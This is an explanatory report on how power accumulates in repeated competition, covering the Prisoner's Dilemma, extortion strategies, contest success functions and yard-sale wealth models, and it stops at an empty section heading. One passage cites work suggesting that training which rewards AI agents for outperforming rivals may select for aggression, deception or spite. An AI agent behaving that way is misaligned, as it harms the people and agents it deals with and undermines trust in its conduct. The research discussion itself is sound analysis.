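# How power accumulation shapes long-run outcomes in repeated competition among agents

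## The question and the concepts it needs

In repeated competition, the same agents face each other over many rounds, and what an agent wins in one round can help it in the next. The agents may be people, firms, states or AI systems. Economists and political scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose two agents each start with one unit of resources. In every round, each agent stakes half of what it holds, they fight, and the winner takes the loser's stake. The odds in the first round are even. The winner then holds 1.5 units and the loser 0.5, so their stakes in the second round are 0.75 and 0.25. If each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its stake, the first winner has a three-in-four chance of winning the second round.

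De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, simulated 10,000 agents under rules of this kind, on a grid where each agent deals only with its four neighbours. Some agents fight, some cooperate, and some exploit the cooperators. Fighters only move around the wealth that cooperators produce, so how much there is to dominate depends on cooperation. If every agent cooperates, holdings climb towards 36 units each. With no cooperators, the total falls to zero, because every agent loses a tenth of its resources each round. Fighters died out when agents staked little in each fight and the temptation to exploit was low. At larger stakes they lived alongside cooperators, and at still larger stakes their numbers fell again.

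So a lead that carries over does not by itself determine who ends up in charge. The question is therefore which agents come to dominate, in particular whether they are the ones that put power before cooperation, and what can stop them or undo their lead.

### Power, and agents that put it first

Political scientists usually start from Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), that A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured this power as the difference between the probability that B acts when A intervenes and the probability that B acts when A doesn't. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and Dahl's threat to fail him for not reading it raises that chance to 99%, then Dahl's power over the student for this one act is 0.98.

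Most models of competition measure something cruder, either resources or fighting strength. Dahl called resources the *base* of power, inert until somebody uses them, and thought that comparing bases helps only if a bigger base tends to get a bigger response. He also doubted that power can be measured on a single scale. A professor can get ten students to turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police can stop about half of the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought any ranking of the two by power would be arbitrary, and anyone who builds a model with only one resource has already chosen such a ranking.

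In this report, *power* is an agent's ability to get its way against others, usually measured by its share of resources or its fighting strength. The words "against others" bring this closer to Max Weber's older definition, which the website Who Rules America quotes alongside Dahl's: the chance of realising one's will even when others resist. *Dominance* is a lasting state in which one agent, or one type of agent, holds most of the power, so winning one round, or even ten, is not enough to establish it.

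A *power-prioritising agent* chooses a gain in power over a gain from cooperation when it cannot have both, whatever its motive. A *power-maximiser* is the extreme case, an agent that values power or growth for its own sake and wants nothing else. But a state that wants only safety may make many of the same choices, because a rival could use an advantage against it.

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states pursue relative or absolute gains. Structural realists assume that states care largely about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with others. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states care mainly about their own absolute gains, and are therefore more hopeful about cooperation. Earlier work attributed the concern for relative gains to states' preferences, but Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations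 Theory*, attributed it to the constraints states face. If he is right, the same state may cooperate in one setting and put power first in another, and changing the setting could encourage cooperation even when nobody can change the state's goals.

The number of actors also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less among more than two. In a later published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof. The dispute is a reason for some caution about two-player examples, which may make rivalry look harsher than it is among many actors.

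The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists a related trait, "positional preferences," among those worth testing for in AI agents. The term means spite, or wanting to end up better off than others.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the threat behind cooperation

To *cooperate* is to choose an action that benefits others even though a different action would give the agent a higher payoff in the short run. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which goes back to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Two players choose at the same time, and the table gives A's payoff first.

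| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game round after round and can react to what happened before. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to study when selfish players will cooperate with no authority above them. The answer depends on how much they care about later rounds. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if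 it comes in the round after that. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

Suppose now that both players follow a simple and unforgiving rule, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1−δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation pays if

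$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiply both sides by 1−δ and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

The numerator is the extra payoff from cheating once, and the denominator is the drop from the cheater's payoff to the punishment payoff. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.3, they are worth about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat fails to deter defection. The threat is believable because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too.

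All of this depends on there being no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* treats this as the Chainstore Paradox and considers even infinite repetition an unsatisfactory solution. Infinite repetition makes cooperation possible, but it also makes many other outcomes possible.

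That is the content of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In plain words: if the players are patient enough, almost any division of the payoffs can last, so long as the game allows it and every player gets more than it could secure with the others set against it. "Can last" means that no player does better by changing course alone. In the game above, a player can always secure 1. So A and B could settle into a pattern where they both cooperate in half of the rounds, and in the other half A defects while B goes on cooperating. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B puts up with this because the alternative is 1. (Some strategies, known as extortion strategies, aim at a lopsided split of this sort on purpose.)

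The theorem is therefore a poor tool for prediction. Rasmusen (1992) used the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that the usual notion of equilibrium rules out almost no behaviour that an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Peace, exploitation and permanent hostility can all occur in equilibrium.

### Winning encounters and spreading through a population

In the lopsided pattern, A does better than B, but agents like A will not necessarily become common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evolutionary versions of the game in which members of a population play each other repeatedly, and those with higher payoffs "reproduce" faster. How fast an agent reproduces depends on its total payoff from everyone it meets.

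A type of agent can spread through a population without ever outscoring an opponent. Suppose one type always defects and another plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Over ten rounds without discounting, the defector beats tit for tat by 14 to 9. Tit for tat can never finish ahead of its opponent, because it never defects first. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, while two defectors earn only 10 each. In a population split evenly between the types, with random meetings, tit for tat averages 19.5 and the defectors 12, so tit for tat spreads. With these payoffs, it needs to make up only slightly more than about 6% of the population to start spreading.

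*The evolution of cooperation* (1981), by Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton, used a model and a computer tournament to make the general case that cooperation based on reciprocity can start among uncooperative agents, thrive among many other strategies, and resist invasion once established.

This distinction matters in practice for AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can duplicate a software agent cheaply, and that the choices of developers, customers and regulators determine which models people keep using and copying. A type of AI agent can therefore spread without any copy of it defeating a rival. But Hammond and colleagues also think it plausible that training that rewards agents for outperforming other agents will select for aggression, deception or spite. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers how a language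 model plays the textbook game weak evidence about its type, partly because the game probably appears in the training data and partly because models behave differently when the game is framed differently.

### When rounds stop being alike

The threshold of 0.5, the folk theorem and the success of tit for tat all depend on the assumption that every round starts from the same position. The payoffs in round 1,000 are the same as in round 1, and an agent that loses badly in one round can punish at full strength in the next.

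Suppose a successful defection also weakens the victim, so that the defector gets *P* instead of 1 in each later round. The minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation is then (5−3)/(5−*P*), which is about 0.67 when *P* = 2 and 1 when *P* = 3. If *P* is above 3, no amount of patience sustains cooperation, because the defector earns more in every later round than it would by cooperating.

In the simulation by de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, the depletion rate is the share of resources every agent loses between rounds. At a rate of 1, agents lose everything, so past wins don't affect later rounds. The main results use a rate of 0.1, which lets agents keep nine tenths of their resources. A lead can also carry over as a score. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), two players fight a series of battles and the history of results decides who gets the prize, so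 a player ahead on points is nearer to winning without being any stronger.

### From strength to chances of winning

Once strength differs between agents, a model needs a rule for what a given difference is worth. That rule is the *contest success function*, a formula that turns the strengths of rivals into their chances of winning or their shares of a prize. The usual version, for an agent of strength *x* against one of strength *y*, is

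$$p = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}.$$

Hirshleifer (1989) took this formula from the economist Gordon Tullock, who had used it for lobbying and similar contests. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* argued that the same idea covers wars, elections, strikes and lawsuits. The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of the contest. The higher it is, the more a given lead in strength raises the stronger side's chance of winning. Hirshleifer called *m* a "mass effect parameter", while Hausken (2016) calls it decisiveness or contest intensity. As *m* falls towards zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which strength doesn't matter, and as *m* grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win.

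The two agents from the beginning, with stakes of 0.75 and 0.25, are a convenient example. The last column gives the stronger agent's expected gain or loss in that round.

| Decisiveness *m* | Stronger agent's chance of winning | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| no limit | 1 | +0.25 |

In the second row, where *m* = 1, the leader wins three rounds in four but gains nothing on average, because it loses as much in the one defeat as it gains in the three wins. Under this rule for stakes, only a decisiveness above 1 favours the leader within a round, although over many rounds luck alone can widen the gap between the two.

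Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call this formula the workhorse of the economics of conflict. Part of its appeal is that it extends easily to any number of rivals and depends only on the ratio of strengths, so 300 against 100 is the same contest as 3 against 1. However, Sorokin and Matros (2026) note in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that standard lottery contests (the case *m* = 1) build in suppression, meaning that extra effort by the leader makes the trailing player's effort less effective. They propose an alternative in which the leader's effort can also make the trailing player's effort more effective.

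Hirshleifer objected that the ratio formula rules out peace between two rational rivals in a single round with a prize at stake. An agent that spends nothing on fighting loses everything to a rival that spends anything at all, so if neither side is spending, the smallest outlay raises one side's chances from 50% to 100%. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead, and thought it suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Under that formula, both sides can remain at peace, or one can surrender without losing everything. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66, and the second spends nothing but still keeps nearly 7% of the prize. Some of the fighting in models that use the ratio formula therefore comes from the formula, whatever the agents' goals.

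## Repeated games in which no lead carries over

In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, past wins make no agent stronger. This is unrealistic for firms or states, but it makes the game a useful baseline, because anything an agent gains by trying to finish ahead cannot come from a lead that compounds. In 2012, it briefly seemed that this gain might be large.

### Forcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can guarantee a player an unfair share of the payoffs whatever the opponent does. Game theorists had generally assumed this was impossible. These strategies need to remember only the previous round. Such a *memory-one* strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. A player can choose these probabilities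 so that the two players' long-run average scores satisfy a fixed linear equation, regardless of how the opponent plays. Press and Dyson called strategies that do this *zero-determinant*, because their proof works by making the determinant of a matrix equal zero.

*Extortion strategies* are the zero-determinant strategies that enforce

$$\text{own score} - 1 = \chi \times (\text{opponent's score} - 1), \qquad \chi > 1,$$

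with the same payoffs as before. Two players who always defect get 1 each, so anything above 1 is surplus, and the extortioner gets χ times as much of it as the opponent. The number χ is the *extortion factor*.

The strategy that Press and Dyson gave for χ = 3 is in the third column of this table.

| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | (own payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
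|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, this change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column therefore averages zero too, which is the extortion equation with χ = 3. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof along these lines that needs no determinants.

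Against an opponent that always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, while the victim averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are about 2.73 and 0.91, which is the three-to-one ratio the strategy enforces.

The victim could defect, but that would only lower its own score. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that kept making small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its own payoff. In all ten runs, with χ set at 5 and different learning paths, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 per round against the extortioner's 3.94. They had numerical evidence that this happens generally, but no proof. A longer memory doesn't protect the victim either, because against a memory-one player any long-memory strategy gets the same result as some memory-one strategy.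 The extortioner is limited, however, by having to give the opponent a reason to cooperate. As χ grows, the most the opponent can earn falls towards 1, which it could get by defecting.

### Why extortioners tend to lose populations

A strategy that does well will spread, and its users then start meeting each other. When two extortioners with χ = 3 meet, each demands three times the other's surplus, which is possible for both only if both surpluses are zero. If both follow the table, they eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. From then on they earn 1 each per round, while two cooperators would earn 3 each.

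In a large population of extortioners and unconditional cooperators who meet at random, each type spreads when it is rare. A lone extortioner among cooperators earns 3.73 per round while they earn 3, and a lone cooperator among extortioners earns 1.91 while they earn 1. The two types balance when extortioners make up four ninths of the population. Everyone then averages about 2.5 per round, so extortion leaves even the extortioners with less than the 3 they would earn if everyone cooperated.

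That outcome occurs against the most gullible cooperators. Tit for tat is itself a zero-determinant strategy with χ = 1, which enforces equal scores, so it and an extortioner each score 1, while two tit-for-tat players each score 3.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) tests a slightly different zero-determinant strategy, which fixes the opponent's score at 2 whatever the opponent does. It competes against win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. The zero-determinant player beats Pavlov in every pairing, by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 with each other, while zero-determinant players earn only 2 because they hold each other to that score. In the equations for an infinitely large population, Pavlov drove the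 zero-determinant strategy extinct from every starting mix that Adami and Hintze tried, including one with 90% zero-determinant players. Simulations with 1,024 agents gave much the same result.

Adami and Hintze then let strategies mutate, starting from a population of only zero-determinant players. Over about 500 generations, the population evolved into forgiving cooperators, even though the zero-determinant strategy has a slight edge over those cooperators when nothing mutates. Its mutants are usually not zero-determinant themselves, and the zero-determinant strategy generally does badly against other strategies that defect. Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant players could avoid this outcome by recognising their own kind and exploiting only outsiders, but they expected the advantage to be short-lived, since opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition.

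Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners help a population out of mutual defection and then disappear, much as tit for tat does. Cooperators have difficulty entering a population of unconditional defectors, but an extortioner earns the same as a defector when the two meet, so extortioners can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift can take over. When the researchers allowed every possible memory-one strategy, evolution did not favour extortion in populations of more than about 10.

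The strategies that do best in large populations are nearly the opposite of extortion. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied *generous* zero-determinant strategies, which are defined relative to the mutual-cooperation payoff, the most that both players can earn at once. When scores fall short of that payoff, the generous player takes the larger share of the loss, so it can never finish ahead of its opponent.

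In simulations, 1,000 populations of 100 players, all restricted to zero-determinant strategies, evolved from extortion to generosity. When populations could explore all memory-one strategies, they spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance, except when the population was very small. Under weak selection, a generous strategy in a population of *N* can resist every mutant only if the opponent's loss is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) of the generous player's loss. At *N* = 100 that fraction is about 0.51, so the generous player can lose at most about twice as much as its opponent.

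### Partners and rivals

Game theorists call a strategy a *rival* if it never ends up with less than its co-player. Extortion and unconditional defection are both rivals. A *partner* settles into full cooperation with any willing co-player, and responds to defection so that the co-player can't do better than the mutual-cooperation payoff. Generous strategies are partners. Tit for tat is both a rival and a partner as long as nobody makes a mistake, but a single accidental defection can start two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other.

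*Dominant strategy in repeated games on networks* (Wang and Li, 2024) showed why it is hard for a player to never fall behind and still be able to restore cooperation. To avoid falling behind, a memory-one player must always defect after a round of mutual defection, since the opponent might defect again and pull ahead. Two such players will therefore defect forever once they have defected in the same round, so a player that can return to cooperation has to be willing to lose to some opponents.

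Wang and Li considered strategies that keep cooperating with cooperators, keep defecting against an opponent that doesn't retaliate, and tolerate some defection. Suppose such a player always retaliates after being exploited, but returns to cooperation after two thirds of the rounds in which both defected. Against an unconditional defector, it averages 0.6 per round and the defector averages 2.6, so it loses by 2. Two such players average 3 each, and two defectors average 1 each, which is also a difference of 2. In a large, evenly mixed population these differences cancel, so a player that forgives less often has the advantage over defectors, despite losing every pairing with them. Wang and Li found that on networks where players mostly meet their own kind, they can forgive more often and still have the advantage.

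They call these strategies dominant, but this result assumes that payoffs only slightly influence who gets copied. The strategies also have no advantage over equally cooperative players who are too tolerant, so a population can drift towards excessive tolerance and become vulnerable to defectors. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed well across diverse conditions.

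Cooperation is even harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) studied a game in which each player decides whether to pay into a pool that the whole group shares. They proved that strategies that sustain cooperation exist for groups of any size if the population is large enough, but that these strategies become rarer as the group grows.

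### Where extortion does pay

Population size matters because an extortioner never plays against itself. In a group of three with two extortioners (χ = 3) and one unconditional cooperator, the extortioners average 2.36 and the cooperator 1.91, so the last cooperator is likely to die out. With four extortioners and one cooperator, the extortioners average only 1.68 because most of their games are with each other, while the cooperator still averages 1.91. The cooperator earns more once the population exceeds 1 + χ. Hilbe and colleagues found the same threshold in a related game, above which win-stay, lose-shift always earns more than extortion. Stewart and Plotkin varied the population from 2 to 1,000 and also found that defecting strategies tend to dominate only in very small populations.

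Extortioners can avoid each other in large populations too if the two sides of the game come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers or rulers and subjects. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first because they adapted quickly to their hosts. In the long run, however, the hosts evolved extortion and the symbionts evolved to cooperate with it. For the parameters they simulated, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side wins because an extortioner that adapted quickly would respond to its victims' cooperation by defecting all the time, which would remove their reason to cooperate.

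The victims in that model and in Press and Dyson's simulation are *selfish learners*, who change their strategy whenever that raises their own payoff. Two selfish learners do badly together. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulated 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies, in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Only about 6% of the pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection.

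The results changed when one of the two players followed a different rule, trying to raise the pair's total payoff when their scores were close and to narrow the gap when they were not. If both players start out defecting, their scores are equal, so this learner occasionally tries cooperating. This lowers its own payoff at first, but by making its cooperation conditional, it can eventually make cooperating the selfish learner's best reply. Most pairs ended up cooperating.

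McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete. If players changed their learning rule about as often as their strategy, selection favoured selfish learning. If they changed it more slowly, so that long-run payoffs decided which rules survived, other rules could invade selfish learning in many of the classic two-player games. Over long periods, extortioners therefore can't rely on finding the selfish learners they need as opponents.

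### Opponents that refuse to bend

A player who suspects that the extortioner might change course has a reason to hold out. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies that have the same effect and called them *unbending*. Against an unbending player, a higher extortion factor χ lowers the extortioner's own score, so a payoff-maximising extortioner will reduce χ until the split is fair. According to *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), many well-known strategies have this property, although nobody had noticed it before.

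One example is PSO Gambler, a memory-one strategy found by a machine-learning search. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the other player. It cooperates about 52% of the time after being exploited and about 12% after mutual defection. These four probabilities imply the following averages.

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner and unconditional cooperator | Extortioner and PSO Gambler |
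|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 and 3.00 | 3.00 and 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 and 2.25 | 1.99 and 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 and 1.91 | 1.91 and 1.30 |
| 5 | 3.94 and 1.59 | 1.86 and 1.17 |

The Gambler still finishes behind the extortioner. At χ = 3, refusing to give in lowers the Gambler's payoff by 0.61 per round and the extortioner's by 1.82.

*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) models extortioners, unconditional cooperators and Gamblers on a 10-by-10 grid where each player interacts with four neighbours. Without Gamblers, extortioners with a high enough extortion factor (χ) could hold half the grid against unconditional cooperators. When Gamblers were present and χ was 4, they became the most common type and extortioners fell below a third. In the paper's analysis, no extortion factor was high enough to let extortioners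 dominate. Selection was very weak in this model, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

People, too, often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players, because people withheld cooperation even though this reduced their own earnings. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people played extortionate or generous programs without knowing their opponents were programs, and concludes that selfish learning can't fully explain how people played.

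*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result. When people knew they were playing a computer and the game went on long enough, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs finished with more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. A plausible reason is that punishing an opponent makes little sense if nothing will change its strategy.

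### When a score buys something

None of these games rewards a player for finishing ahead of a particular opponent, but *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) added such a reward. Pairs of students played 49 rounds for money. In some pairs, either a designated player or whichever player did better could earn an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead. Without the bonus, players cooperated about 55% of the time, and some played much like generous zero-determinant strategies. With it, cooperation fell to 35%, and the players who won the bonus tended to play like extortioners. Their partners defected to discipline them, but the extortioners didn't give way. They earned less from the rounds themselves than the generous players had in the games with no bonus, so extortion paid only because of the €10.

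That bonus came once, at the end, and made no player stronger. Players can also start out unequal. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in both a model and an experiment that extortion emerges readily when players differ in strategic power (*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*).

If players could spend their winnings on fighting, the extortioner with χ = 3 would have 41 units for every 21 its victim had. Under the ratio formula from the previous section, it would win about 66% of fights between them at a decisiveness of 1 and 79% at a decisiveness of 2. The victim would have helped create this gap by making its best reply in every round. Two players who had cooperated with each other would have 33 units each, so the extortioner would also be the favourite against either of them, winning about 55% of fights at a decisiveness of 1. If it had met a PSO Gambler instead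 of this victim, it would have only about 21 units and would win 39% of fights against a cooperator at the same decisiveness.

The population results also depend on the assumption that successful strategies spread by being copied. Extortioners fail in large populations because they become common and have to play each other. A single extortioner that turned its winnings into strength could grow without being copied, so it would never meet another extortioner. Its position would be closer to that of an extortioner in the group of three than to that of one in a population of a thousand.

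## How a lead grows into a larger lead

An extortioner that could turn its score into strength would start the next round ahead. Whether that lead then grows or shrinks depends on the game's rule for turning gains in one round into gains in the next. The numbers in the worked examples below are made up unless they come from a named study.

### Reinvestment

Suppose one agent's resources grow by 12% a round and everyone else's by 10%, and the faster agent starts with a tenth of the total. Each round, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.8%. To get from a tenth to nine tenths, the ratio has to go from 1:9 to 9:1, which is a factor of 81. The number of rounds this takes is

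$$n = \frac{\ln 81}{\ln(1.12/1.10)} \approx 244.$$

The agent passes the halfway mark after about 122 rounds. If it grew by 15% a round instead of 12%, it would reach nine tenths after about 99 rounds.

The agent wins here because it grows faster, regardless of its size. An agent that starts with 60% of the total and grows at the same rate as its rival still has 60% after a thousand rounds. A lead in size produces a larger share only if size itself raises the growth rate, for instance because a big firm can borrow more cheaply. If size lowers the growth rate, the lead shrinks. Suppose that in each round, the smaller of two agents grows by 12% and the larger by 10%. A 60:40 split is then almost even after 23 rounds and stays that way.

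The slower agents also get richer. At 10% growth per round, they hold about 12.6 billion times their starting amount after 244 rounds, though no real growth lasts that long. Losing share harms them only if the leader can use its larger share against them, as it can in a contest.

### Contests that feed into the next contest

Two agents start with a 60:40 split of resources. In each round, both put everything they have into a contest and divide the total, using the contest success function as a formula for shares. Each enters the next round with what it received. If the leader has *r* times as much as its rival before a round, it has *r* to the power *m* times as much afterwards, where *m* is the decisiveness. The table gives the leader's share.

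| Decisiveness *m* | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Any lead eventually grows into dominance if decisiveness (*m*) is above 1 and disappears if it is below 1. At *m* = 1.1, a leader starting at 60:40 takes 18 rounds to reach a 90% share. At *m* = 2, even a leader starting at 51:49 reaches 93% in six rounds.

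These agents cannot choose how hard to fight, which matters a great deal. Luck also plays no part, because the formula gives them shares rather than chances of winning. With chances, a lead can grow even when every contest is fair.

### Luck alone

Researchers who borrow methods from statistical physics use *asset exchange models* to study how a lead grows. In these models, agents meet in pairs and one gives some wealth to the other. The best-known is the *yard-sale model*, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002, according to *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020). Each pair flips a fair coin, and the loser pays the winner a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth.

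Suppose a poor agent repeatedly bets 10% of its current wealth against a much richer one. If it wins once and loses once, in either order, it has 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of what it started with. After a hundred wins and a hundred losses, it has about 37%, and the richer agent has gained the rest. This happens even though each bet is fair, with the poor agent as likely to gain 10% as to lose 10%. Its average wealth across all possible sequences of wins and losses stays the same, because large gains in a few very lucky sequences offset the losses in most of the others.

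*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) gives a new proof that this process almost surely ends in *condensation*, where one agent owns everything. Because every flip is fair, an agent's expected share never changes, so its chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share. An agent that starts with 60% has a 60% chance. If a hundred agents start equal, each has a 1% chance, and one of them still almost surely ends up with everything. Dominance in this model therefore doesn't show that the winner was more able or cared more about power.

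The result depends heavily on whose wealth determines the stake. In a *theft-and-fraud* model, the stake is a fraction of the loser's wealth. If two agents hold 60 and 40 and the fraction is 10%, the richer agent wins 4 or loses 6, so it loses 1 on average and its lead tends to shrink. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that wealth under this rule settles into a steady distribution because the rich have much more to lose in each exchange. But a rich agent that wants a profit would refuse such a bet, so someone would have to force it to take part. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) notes that if agents could refuse, trade would stop as soon as their wealth differed. The yard-sale rule gives neither agent a reason to refuse, so agents who trade voluntarily would tend to end up with that rule, which concentrates wealth.

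Giving poorer agents better odds stops wealth from concentrating only if the advantage is large enough. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) points out that wealth can concentrate even when each coin toss favours the poorer agent. A poor agent that stakes 10% of its wealth each time has to win about 52.5% of the time to hold its position in a typical run, and one that stakes half has to win 63% of the time. Redistribution can also stop wealth from concentrating.

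In many real exchanges the odds favour the rich. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) discusses a coin biased towards the richer agent in proportion to the wealth gap, so equal agents still face even odds. With some redistribution added, one agent can end up with a large share of all wealth while the rest remains spread among the others in an ordinary distribution.

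### Choosing the next game

A winner can also use its position to change the rules. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2019) models two players who move from game to game. Each game gives both players two choices, and each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. There are 144 such games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players start with a random game, and whoever earns more picks the next one. That player can pick only a neighbouring game, which differs from the current one by a swap of two adjacent ranks, such as one player's 3 and 4. The process ends when the player who picks prefers the current game to all its neighbours.

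A player that cares only about its own payoff looks for a game with a single stable outcome that gives it its top result. Of the 144 games, 54 meet this condition. Half of these are "win-win" games, in which the same outcome is best for both players, compared with a quarter of all games. Win-win games are more common here even though the player ignores fairness, because an outcome is stable only if the other player is also unwilling to switch to its other choice. A player would never switch away from its best outcome, would always switch away from its worst, and would switch away from the two in between only in some cases. The other player's best outcome is therefore twice as common among stable outcomes as among outcomes in general.

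If the leader also wants to widen the gap when it can do so without lowering its own payoff, none of the games it settles on are win-win. If it prefers a larger total payoff for the pair, all of them are. The leader gets its best result in every case, but its goals determine whether the other player does too. A leader that wants relative gains therefore keeps widening its lead every round, while one that wants absolute gains has an even chance of settling on a game where the gap stops growing.

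This depends on there being only two players. With six, fewer than one game in a billion gives everyone their top result, and selfish leaders tend to settle on games that suit only themselves. Frey and Atkisson conclude that in large groups, indifference to others leads to outcomes that are hard to distinguish from those of active hostility to equality. Their players only rank outcomes and never build up strength, so the model covers control of the rules but not the effects of growing resources.

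### Buying support

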